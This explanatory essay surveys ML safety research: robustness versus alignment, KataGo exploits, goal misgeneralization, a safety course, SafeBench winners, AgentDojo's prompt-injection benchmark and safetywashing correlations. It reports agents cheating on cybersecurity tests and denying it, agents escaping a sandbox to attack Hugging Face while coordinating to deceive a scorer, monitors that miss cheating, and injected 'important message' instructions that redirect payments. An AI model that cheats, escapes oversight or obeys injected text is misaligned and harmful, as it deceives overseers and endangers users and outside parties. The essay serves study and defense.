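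Telling an agent not to cheat is a simple form of the alignment remedy. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the computers that ran the test, much as human attackers adapt to a new defense.

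Strengthening the scorer would not remove all of the danger either. In July 2026, proxy gaming by OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark led to a real cyberattack. The agents escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

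### Superhuman Go programs

Hendrycks and his co-author wrote in 2022 that general progress in AI barely helped adversarial robustness, which suggests that the problem may not shrink as reward models improve. The board game Go provides a clean test of whether more skilled systems are automatically more robust. Programs play it far better than any person, and the rules settle exactly who has won, so a badly chosen goal can't be the cause of a defeat.

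In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could easily beat it. Gleave had earlier led the research on attacking game-playing agents that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* cites when it compares proxy gaming with adversarial examples.

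The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses every stone in it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the attack and used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to resemble the attack, ran many rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and built a Go program on a different type of network. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with new versions of the ring. The researchers concluded that the training games needed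 more variety and that the defenders did not generalize well enough from the attacks they had seen.

Superhuman skill at Go did not bring robustness in this case, even with a defense aimed at a single type of attack. A reward model seems harder to protect, since there are no fixed rules for deciding which of two essays is better, as there are for deciding who won a game of Go. But a developer can stop optimizing against a reward model before true reward falls, while a Go program has to respond to whatever its opponent plays. Progress may still help with robustness. Newer language models resist prompt injection much better than older ones, though probably in large part because developers trained them to.

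### Competent errors

KataGo misjudged the board while pursuing the right goal, but an agent can also skillfully pursue the wrong one. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* calls failures like the assistant's misbooked flight "competent errors" and discusses them with Black Swans. The alignment section describes a very similar failure, in which a system's actual objective differs from the one its designers wrote down. Both discussions cite *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) by Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

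Many researchers now call this goal misgeneralization. In one experiment, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. The reward was correct, but going right had always earned it, so training could not distinguish that goal from getting the coin. The researchers first published the work in 2021 as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and later renamed it *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replacing a robustness term with an alignment term.

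This can be called a robustness failure because a distribution shift triggers it and more varied training reduces it. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent went for it more often. It can also be called an alignment failure because the agent lost none of its skill, and greater skill would only make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

The definitions in the 2022 post lean toward treating the moved-coin case as an alignment problem, because Hendrycks and his co-author extend alignment to models that pursue the wrong goals "explicitly or operationally". But the moved coin is outside the model, which in their terms points to robustness, so the definitions do not settle which it is. A participant in a later course built on the four areas also questioned the border between robustness and alignment.

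The choice of label affects what people test. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of ordinary levels and 55% of changed ones. A standard robustness benchmark measures the drop but doesn't show whether the agent became clumsy or competently did something else. To tell the difference, testers have to record what the agent did in the levels it failed.

### Anomalies that attackers disguise

Robustness and monitoring both involve detecting adversarial anomalies, which are unusual inputs or behavior that an attacker has designed to cause harm or escape notice. In its robustness section, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* suggests detecting such inputs or giving them low confidence. Its monitoring section covers malicious users who adopt new strategies and may use machine learning to avoid detection.

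An anomaly detector is usually a learned model, so an attacker can search for its mistakes. If a detector misses 1% of hostile inputs and its misses are independent, someone who tries 100 variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The operator can make the detector stricter, but if it then flags 1% of harmless inputs, a service that gets a million harmless requests a day will raise 10,000 false alarms daily.

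The 2021 paper cites work from 2020 in which Julian Bitterwolf, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein tried to solve this with mathematical guarantees. They trained image classifiers for which they could prove that no small change to some unfamiliar pictures would make the classifier confident. Like the certificates from randomized smoothing, the guarantee does not cover larger changes. In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author still described adversarial anomaly detection as more neglected than the rest of the field.

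Monitors that look for cheating now face the same difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a language model that reads the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions and flags any step that goes outside the task's permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. The institute checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had found, but it may still miss some cases, so the reported rates are minimums. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the institute's tests on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

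If developers penalize an agent whenever a monitor catches it cheating, training will also favor any cheating the monitor misses. The monitor then becomes another learned scorer that the agent can exploit, so its robustness matters as much as the reward model's.

### What the division gains and loses

Separating robustness from alignment and monitoring is more useful for measuring systems than for deciding what to work on. Separate tests can show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's results, Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. A company choosing an agent to read untrusted email could not see this difference in a single safety score.

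Keeping alignment separate also prevents people from expecting too much of robust reward models. Hendrycks and his co-author write that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimize, but that is true only if the human judgments it learned from were right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, and won approval for it. A reward model that predicted those judgments perfectly would have given the hand the same high score. The 2022 post also includes the objection that two intelligent systems might collude, in which case the scorer's resistance to attack would not matter.

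The main drawback of the division is that it hides some problems that belong to two areas. The ratings in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* mark adversarial robustness as crowded, although most researchers in that area were studying small changes to photographs. A researcher who followed the ratings might avoid adversarial robustness entirely, including the work on reward models that the alignment section describes as essential. The text explains this connection, but the ratings do not reflect it. Competent errors and adversarial anomaly detection are not separate entries among the twelve problems, so the paper does not rate them.

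## The course and textbooks built on the four areas

In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety announced *Introduction to ML Safety*, a free online course built on the four areas. Hendrycks had worked on it for eight months. The course taught robustness, monitoring and alignment as separate subjects, and at least one participant had trouble telling them apart.

The Center for AI Safety's *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* describes the course as intended for people who already know machine learning, including researchers who want to move into safety and undergraduates starting out in research. The best existing course, Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals*, covered concepts. No course covered experimental work on ML safety or had the lectures, readings and assignments that a university would expect. Most introductory material also assumed a reader who was unusually open to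 the idea of existential risk, and the Center did not want to assume this of ML researchers. The 2021 paper made a similar allowance for its academic readers.

### Seven parts, with hazard analysis before robustness

| Part | Lectures | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; deep learning review | One written, one programming |
| Hazard analysis | Risk decomposition; accident models; Black Swans | One written |
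| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; Black Swan robustness | One written, one programming |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; trojans (backdoors); detecting emergent behavior | One written, two programming |
| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion; machine ethics | One written, one programming |
| Systemic safety | ML for improved decision-making; ML for cyberdefense; cooperative AI | – |
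| Additional existential risk discussion | Overview; possible existential hazards; balance between safety and capabilities; human–AI coevolution; review | Final reflection |

Two of the 23 lectures, on power aversion and coevolution, were not ready when the course launched. Robustness has two lectures and monitoring has five. That fits the 2021 ratings, in which all three monitoring problems received the top score for importance and neither robustness problem did.

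The course still puts robustness first among the four areas, but it now teaches hazard analysis before them. The 2021 paper put its risk formula in an appendix, while the course teaches it before the areas it connects. The Center reasons that nobody knows how closely AI safety resembles the safety of cars or aircraft, so students should begin with lessons that have held across many industries. Some of those industries, such as information security and defense, also have to deal with attackers.

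The lecture on accident models compares several ways of explaining accidents. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. A bow tie diagram puts the accident in the middle, with barriers that prevent it on one side and barriers that limit the damage on the other. The lecture also covers the Swiss cheese model from the 2021 paper. All three methods follow chains of causes, so they can miss accidents in which every part works as designed, as may happen when many trading programs react to each other. The lecture therefore adds the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a property of the whole system.

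The third hazard lecture explains where extreme events come from, and one source is a process in which effects multiply. Suppose damage starts at 1 and each of ten events either doubles or halves it, with equal chances. The typical result is 1 and the average is about 9.3, but one case in 1,024 reaches 1,024, or 110 times the average. If each event instead added either 2 or 0.5 to a total that started at zero, the worst case would be 20, only 1.6 times the average of 12.5. An engineer who expects effects to add will be badly unprepared for a process in which they multiply.

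### What the robustness part teaches

The first robustness lecture covers attacks, according to the course's *Schedule*. Students learn projected gradient descent, the usual search for the worst δ in adversarial training, which trims the total change to within the limit ε after each step. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack, which is harder, must produce a particular one. The lecture also distinguishes white-box attackers, who have a copy of the network, from black-box attackers, who don't. Its other topics are attacks that transfer between networks, attacks on text, unforeseen attacks and robustness certificates.

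The Center justifies the lecture partly by the need for reward models that hold up under optimization. It also hopes that certificates might one day guarantee that a model will not take a "treacherous turn", in which it behaves well only until it can safely misbehave. Current certificates are far from providing that guarantee. A certificate from randomized smoothing covers small changes to one input, whereas a treacherous turn would be a response to a change in the model's circumstances.

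The second lecture covers Black Swan robustness through stress tests, mismatches between training and test data, and simulated scenarios. Its benchmarks include ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. A later advertisement from the Center for AI Safety, *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, lists data augmentation, the choice of network design, and pretraining (training a network on a large, general dataset before its main task) as remedies.

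Students answer review questions on both lectures in the written assignment and implement methods from adversarial robustness in the programming assignment. The schedule lists the programming assignment with the lecture on attacks and no coding work with the lecture on Black Swans, so students who wrote robustness code practiced on the half of the subject that the 2021 paper had rated as crowded. In a later version of the course, students picked two of four programming assignments and could finish without writing any robustness code.

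### Who took the course

The course's first students were in ML Safety Scholars, a paid online summer program that the Center ran in 2022, mostly for undergraduates. The program began with two weeks of machine learning and three of deep learning, followed by three weeks on safety and an optional project.

Its curriculum, *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, made "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" required reading in the fifth week. Students had to summarize every section and then name a strength or weakness that the paper did not mention. The sixth week covered seven lectures: the background, hazard analysis and both robustness lectures. For discussion, students read the robustness section of the 2022 post "Open Problems in AI X-Risk" and picked out its strongest and weakest arguments. They also considered which methods from the lecture would be most useful against existential risk. Madry's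 2017 paper on adversarial training was optional.

Thomas Woodside, who managed the program and wrote the 2022 post with Hendrycks, published a report on it. More than 450 people applied, the Center admitted just over 100, and 63 graduated. Of the 41 who dropped out, 13 gave personal, family or health reasons, 12 wanted to spend the time on other things, and 8 had plagiarized. Students found deep learning so hard that they spent about two weeks on safety instead of three.

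Among the graduates surveyed, 44 said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. The survey left out everyone who had quit. It also included few of the skeptics the course was meant for, since 90% of graduates had already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in it. This is unsurprising because the Center had advertised mainly on those communities' websites.

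The Center did not repeat the summer program. It replaced it with an eight-week course that assumed knowledge of deep learning and took far less time:

| Run | Dates | Expected hours a week | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | Summer 2022 | 30–40 | $4,500 |
| Introduction to ML Safety, autumn | 26 September – 18 November 2022 | At least 5 | $1,000 |
| Introduction to ML Safety, spring | 20 February – 21 April 2023 | At least 5 | $500 |
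| Introduction to ML Safety, summer | 12 June – 14 August 2023 | 5–10 | $500 |

For the autumn run, the Center for AI Safety offered one track for newcomers and another for people who already knew the arguments about existential risk. Students could meet in person if someone at their university led a section, and the Center paid those leaders about $30 an hour. *AISN #28* (2023), the Center's review of the year, counts about 100 students, researchers and engineers across the two online runs of 2023. It does not report how many finished or give a separate figure for university groups. Anyone could also work through the materials alone, so this figure is a minimum for the course's reach.

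The Center for AI Safety's later *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* compares such programs by the years of research they produce, adjusted for factors such as the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance to safety. It estimates that ML Safety Scholars yielded 19 adjusted research years per million dollars, against 340 for small stipends to undergraduates who already had a research opportunity. Most of the inputs are quick guesses, so the ranking is rough. The Center also rated research on trojans, a part of monitoring, as ten times as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, though its course started with robustness.

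### A participant's objections

About a month after the launch, an engineer from the oil and gas industry finished the lectures and wrote a detailed review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The engineer had never worked in machine learning but knew industrial safety well, and praised the course for using industrial safety methods. The review includes Woodside's replies beside the criticisms.

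One complaint was that the four areas were "rather fuzzy". Under the Swiss cheese picture, each area should be a barrier, and the reviewer doubted that systemic safety was one. Woodside answered that some of it is, such as work that stops attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models. The reviewer also doubted that monitoring could prevent harm, since it identifies hazards only after release. Replying to a related point, Woodside said that an anomaly detector could recognize a situation in which an AI system would be dangerous and stop people from using it there. The reviewer later made a similar argument, using the example of a wet-floor alarm that prevents a fall.

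These replies show that each area can work as a barrier, but one barrier can belong to two areas. The reviewer raised this about robustness and alignment, asking why a model isn't aligned if its goals carry over reliably from training to use. Woodside did not reply, but the reviewer suggested that the developers may have trained the model on the wrong goal.

That answer separates the two ideas but does not settle where to put an agent that learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, like the one that ran past the moved coin. When a reader of the course announcement proposed adding the paper on that experiment, the Center put it under monitoring, with the lecture on emergent behavior, but said it would probably fit better in an upcoming lecture. For a time, then, the paper was in a third area, although its original title included "robustness" and the 2021 paper had discussed its subject under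 both robustness and alignment.

The reviewer also saw no difference between the two robustness lectures, because both seemed to be mainly about adversarial training. Woodside did not reply to this either. Adversarial training does differ from most data augmentation, since it searches for the change that most harms a particular network's performance, while most augmentation alters pictures without using the network. But the lectures overlap, because the second includes "adversarial distribution shifts" and covers PixMix, an augmentation method that improves resistance to attacks as well as to blur and noise.

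The reviewer's other criticism of the second lecture, which is harder to answer, was that its examples did not involve particularly extreme events and that their consequences seemed no worse than those in the lecture on attacks. The examples were mild because the benchmarks consisted of distorted photographs and cartoon versions of familiar objects, which are unusual inputs but far less extreme than a market crash. The 2021 paper had called for simulated markets and environments with sudden shocks, but in 2022 the field had image datasets to teach instead.

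Finally, the reviewer was not convinced that rotating pictures to improve an image classifier would help align a far more powerful system. Woodside agreed, but thought such methods could give insight into what general robustness would require. Some evidence for his view came the following year, in 2023, when researchers including members of the Center built an automated attack that got past the safeguards of GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2. It used the same kind of search as attacks on photographs. The idea carried over to text much better for attackers than for defenders, who have no natural counterpart there to the limit ε.

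The reviewer also made two smaller objections to the opening part on hazards, and neither got a reply. The first was that the course introduces STAMP but never applies it, which weakens the case for teaching it first. The second was a question about how robustness could reduce vulnerability. The reviewer took vulnerability to mean how bad an accident is, and robustness to mean how well a model generalizes. In the formula, vulnerability covers both the chance and the severity of harm, so a model that makes fewer errors in unusual conditions reduces it.

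### Later changes to the labels and the order

At some point the Center for AI Safety renamed one of the areas. The README in the repository for its course, *Introduction to ML Safety*, describes "reducing inherent ML system hazards" as "Control", while an archived copy of its *ML Safety* website has almost the same sentence with the label "Alignment". Neither page explains the choice. "Control" is close to Hendrycks's 2021 description of alignment as "steering" ML systems, which the paper's later abstract had dropped.

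Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), went back to the label "Alignment" but changed the order of the areas. According to the contents list on its website, *Print edition*, the chapter on the safety of single AI systems covers monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety, in that order, and ends with the relation between safety and general capabilities. Safety engineering, which had opened the course as hazard analysis, has its own chapter after all four areas.

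Robustness no longer came first in the textbook, which was written for a different audience. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* describes the textbook and its accompanying course as non-technical, and adversarial examples would have been an unfamiliar starting point for readers without a background in machine learning. The change is consistent with robustness having come first in 2021 to suit ML researchers, though Hendrycks may have had other reasons. It also shows that he could explain monitoring without explaining robustness first.

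The division also found some use outside the Center. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long reference work by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, adopted the same four areas. Neither Gabriel nor his coauthors had worked on the 2021 paper, so their use of the areas is better evidence of wider influence than Hendrycks's own course and textbook.

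## Benchmarks, prizes and the test against general capabilities

From 2022 the four areas also served as categories for prizes, which could reach researchers who would never take a course on safety.

A 2022 issue of the ML Safety Newsletter advertised an ML Safety Workshop at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. The workshop sought papers on robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and offered $100,000 in prizes. Half of the money was for the best papers, and the other half was for papers that explained how their work would reduce catastrophic or existential risks and engaged with existing arguments about those risks. The organizers believed that no earlier workshop at a leading ML conference had discussed existential risk so openly, and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" had approached the same academic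 readers more cautiously.

The newsletter also listed other competitions, which offered $50,000 for detecting trojans, $625,000 for forecasting world events, $100,000 for recognizing morally ambiguous situations and $250,000 for finding tasks at which language models get worse as they get larger. None of these was about robustness, which may reflect the 2021 judgment that adversarial robustness already had plenty of researchers.

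### The cancelled contest

In October 2022 the Center for AI Safety announced a contest for benchmark ideas. According to the center's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, each winning idea would earn $50,000 to $100,000, and the total would be between $100,000 and $500,000, depending on the quality of the entries. Entrants needed only a short write-up explaining how to build the benchmark. Hendrycks was to judge the entries with the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Collin Burns.

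The announcement called the fourth area "Safety Applications" but described it much as the course had described systemic safety. It listed alignment first and robustness third.

The contest was due to accept entries until August 2023, but the Center cancelled it. According to a reply under the announcement, the reason was the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The money had come through the Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic arm.

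### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety ran a similar competition, SafeBench, from March 2024, this time with $250,000 from the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. In the announcement, the Center kept the label "Safety Applications" but put robustness first again. It posted both announcements on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the change of order can't be due to different readers.

SafeBench required finished benchmarks and excluded any released before the competition opened. Entries also had to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", so that the prizes would not reward general progress in AI. Hendrycks judged the entries with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Bo Li of the University of Chicago and Mark Greaves of the research program AI2050.

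The competition received nearly 100 entries by its February 2025 deadline, and eight won, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents obey instructions that attackers hide in the material they read |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Backdoors in language models |
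| Cybench | $50,000 | Skill at 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Skill at finding mistakes in instructions for biology experiments |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Skill at exploiting 40 critical security flaws in real web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether jailbreaks written for text models also work on models that accept images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Methods for detecting models that misbehave only when they are unlikely to be caught |
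| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What models know about themselves and their circumstances |

On its page about the winners, the Center for AI Safety wrote that robustness was the most popular category among the entries, though it gave no numbers. This fits the 2021 rating of adversarial robustness as a crowded field. The Center defined the category as covering "adversaries and highly unusual situations", but the two winners that fit it most clearly, AgentDojo and JailBreakV, are both about attackers. None of the eight winners tests how a system copes with a rare event that nobody planned.

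Cybench, CVE-Bench and BioLP-bench measure abilities that should improve as models become more capable, which seems to conflict with the rule on separating safety from capabilities. But these abilities are dangerous, so a high score is a warning, and a developer could not easily present it as progress on safety.

### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, simulates workplaces in which an agent has to do a job for a user while reading material that an attacker may have altered.

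An agent in AgentDojo receives a request, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and a set of tools for reading and changing a simulated world. It has to decide which tools to use and in what order, and a request can take up to 18 steps. The simulation records every change, so an email the agent sends or a payment it makes affects later steps.

There are four workplaces. In each one, the researchers paired every user request with every attacker's goal:

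| Workplace | Tools | User requests | Attackers' goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar and files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The data contain blank slots where an outsider could plausibly write something, such as the body of an email or the text of a web page. For each user request, the researchers wrote down the sequence of steps that solves it, so they can choose slots that the agent will read while doing the job. A program then fills the slots with the attacker's text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this text sits inside realistic content and isn't just appended to the end of a tool's output.

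The main attack in the 2024 tests was an "important message" written as if by the user. It addressed the agent by its model's name, with instructions to do the attacker's task before the original one. One of the attacker's goals in the banking tests was to have the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

### Scoring usefulness and security together

A short program checks each result by inspecting the state of the simulated world, for instance by looking for a payment to the attacker after an attack on the banking agent. Some earlier benchmarks asked a language model to judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

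They report three scores:

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Benign utility | Share of user requests that the agent completes when there is no attack |
| Utility under attack | Share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the request and does nothing for the attacker |
| Targeted attack success rate | Share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met |

The attack success rate can be misleading without the other scores, because an agent that does nothing has a perfect rate of zero. *Your prompt injection defense metric might be lying to you* reports that training against injections seemed to improve one small model, Mistral-Nemo, by 82 percentage points. But the model had stopped obeying attackers because it had almost stopped using tools. On 89 prompts that contained no attack, the number of times it used a tool fell from 65 to one.

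Utility under attack also measures the disruption caused by attacks that fail to achieve the attacker's goal. If an agent completes 90% of requests normally but 60% under attack, the attacks have stopped it from doing a third of its usual work, even if their success rate is zero.

AgentDojo therefore meets the SafeBench rule better than a benchmark with a single score would. Its benign utility metric measures general ability and its attack success rate measures security, so a reader can see whether a new model or defense has improved one while worsening the other.

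### Results from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the best models completed less than two-thirds of AgentDojo's requests even without an attack. An "important message" attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o that correctly named both the user and the model succeeded 47.7% of the time. Getting the user's name wrong cut this to 23.2%, so a real attacker who has to guess the name may do much worse. In the Slack workplace, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time.

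The attacker never achieved one goal in the travel workplace, which was to make the agent both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did one of the two.

In the most effective defense, the agent chose the tools it would need before reading any untrusted material and gave up the rest. An agent summarizing email keeps only the tool for reading messages, so it can't send one for an attacker. This reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. But in 17% of the combinations of user request and attack, the request required the tools that the attacker wanted. The method also fails when the agent can't plan ahead, for example when it must read an email to find out what to do.

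Debenedetti and colleagues wanted AgentDojo to change as attackers and defenders improved, and other researchers have extended it. *agentdojo inspect*, a US government version, fixed bugs, removed poor tasks, and added attacks that steal data in bulk or run an attacker's code on the user's computer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* database has results for about three-quarters of the possible pairings of 29 agents with 1,081 items.

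Tests with the 2024 attack are now much less informative. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran it on two current models, with 20 banking combinations for each condition, and it never succeeded against a model without an added defense. However, the attack still made one of the models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, much less useful. It completed every request when there was no attack but only 60% under attack.

With only 20 combinations, an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail every time in about 5% of tests. Spotlighting, a defense that puts markers around whatever the tools return and tells the model to ignore instructions inside them, did not help. With it, the attack succeeded in two of 20 cases on one model, a difference small enough to be chance. The test also included a gateway that checked each action outside the model. Under attack, the gateway blocked seven actions that the models attempted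 on the attacker's behalf, so the models were less resistant than a success rate of zero suggests. The gateway also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of requests completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%.

Models may resist the "important message" attack because developers have had two years to prepare for it. Dziemian and colleagues warn that fixed security benchmarks go out of date quickly, since new attacks can beat defenses that had reported an attack success rate of zero. Researchers have extended AgentDojo with a method that keeps rewriting an injection to get past a particular defense, and many defenses then gave only limited protection. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also recommends giving the attacker several attempts.

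Other benchmarks have the same problem. *FrontierBreach*, from the AI security company PromptArmor, describes itself as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in making its own test look harder than others, but if the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon has saturated the other known benchmarks.

### Whether general progress brings robustness

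The SafeBench rule assumes that safety and general capabilities can vary separately. If larger models are automatically more robust, a robustness benchmark mostly measures model size. Safety researchers would then gain little by working on robustness, since ordinary progress would solve the problem anyway.

In the 2022 post, Hendrycks and his co-author asked how much general progress would help with each safety problem and, separately, to what extent work on it would speed up general progress. They answered that general progress barely helped with adversarial robustness. Nearly all the methods for making image classifiers robust also failed to improve general capabilities, and adversarial training greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. They also criticized the field for this loss of accuracy, because developers are less likely to adopt a safety measure that makes a product worse.

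They noted one exception: training language models on examples that people had written to fool them seemed to make the models more capable in general.

The engineer who reviewed the Center's course was not convinced that robustness could be separated from general capabilities. The engineer wrote in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* that making an image classifier resist adversarial examples did not seem "fundamentally different" from making it better at classifying images. Woodside replied that the two were anticorrelated, since robust models tend to be less accurate.

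Recognizing a cat in an altered photograph is an ability, and the engineer was right that the boundary is partly a matter of definition. Woodside also had a point about what happens in practice when developers train for this ability. Whether his answer applies to robustness in general depends on the test.

### Building one score for capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capabilities. They define "safetywashing" as presenting progress in general capabilities as progress on safety, as when a company trains a larger model and advertises its higher score on a safety test. Most of the researchers were at the Center for AI Safety, and Hendrycks contributed the idea.

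They began with 12 ordinary language-model benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating the others.

They then calculated the first principal component, PC₁. It is the set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the models' combined scores differ from each other as much as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win.) The capability score of model i is

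score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

If there were only two benchmarks and their scores tended to rise together, each would have a weight of about 0.71. A model with rescaled results of 1.2 and 0.8 would then score 0.71 × 1.2 + 0.71 × 0.8, or about 1.4. Among the real models, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-2 7B scored −1.86 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

This one score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the 26 chat models tested. Models that do well on one of the 12 benchmarks usually do well on the others, so a single number is a reasonable summary.

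For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety results and their capability scores. This compares two rankings. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. They reversed scores where necessary so that a higher number always meant a safer model. The formula assumes that no two models tie.

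For comparison, Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 81.5% between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two US college admission tests meant to measure similar skills. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

### Robustness tests against the capability score

They also made the comparison for eight robustness tests. For the two image tests, they used accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs instead of the capability score.

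| Test | What it consists of | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions about whether one statement follows from another, collected to fool earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger changes | 45.8% | 48.5% |
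| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 jailbreak templates that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model writes and refines | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | An automatic search for text that gets a request past a model's safeguards | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that image classifiers find difficult | 97.9% | – |
| PGD | Pixel changes of up to 8/255 | −41.8% | – |

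ANLI scores followed general capability as closely as SAT scores follow ACT scores. The benchmark consists of questions that fooled the models of the time, and later models answered more of them simply because they were better at reading. This agrees with the exception in the 2022 post. For AdvGLUE, Ren and colleagues tested the same kinds of question without the attacker's changes and found a correlation of 61.7%, so the changes had done almost nothing to separate robustness from ordinary language ability.

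The opposite was true for jailbreaks and pixel attacks, where more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to attack. The negative correlations for jailbreaks are uncertain. With 26 models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations beyond about ±39%, and only the one for TAP is that strong. The data therefore support the 2022 claim that general progress barely helps against attacks, but they are weak evidence that it makes models more vulnerable.

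The result for pixel changes is firmer because it comes from 63 image classifiers, and it also supports Woodside. All 63 had undergone adversarial training, and those that were more accurate on ordinary photographs tended to resist attacks less. The result for ImageNet-A supports the engineer, since the ability to classify difficult images was almost the same as the general ability to classify images.

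ImageNet-A, the benchmark that followed general capabilities most closely, is closer to the 2021 agenda's problem of unusual situations than to its problem of attackers who search for a weakness. General progress may therefore bring some robustness to unusual inputs. But the study doesn't show that larger models will handle Black Swans, because hard photographs are mild examples of rare events and the study included nothing like the Flash Crash.

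### What the correlations can and cannot settle

Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how strongly every new safety benchmark correlates with capabilities, and that they design benchmarks for which this correlation is low. They also want companies to claim safety progress only when safety has improved more than general capabilities. They doubt that good habits alone would be enough. In 2019, for example, Hendrycks and Dietterich built a correction for ordinary accuracy into ImageNet-C, but later research on corruptions moved toward measures that correlate more closely with capabilities.

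They also doubt that argument can settle the matter. One argument is that a superintelligent system would surely not fall for tiny pixel changes, so scaling will solve the problem. Others reply that attackers will improve as fast as defenders. Both arguments sound plausible, but neither implies that the results for ANLI and GCG would differ so much.

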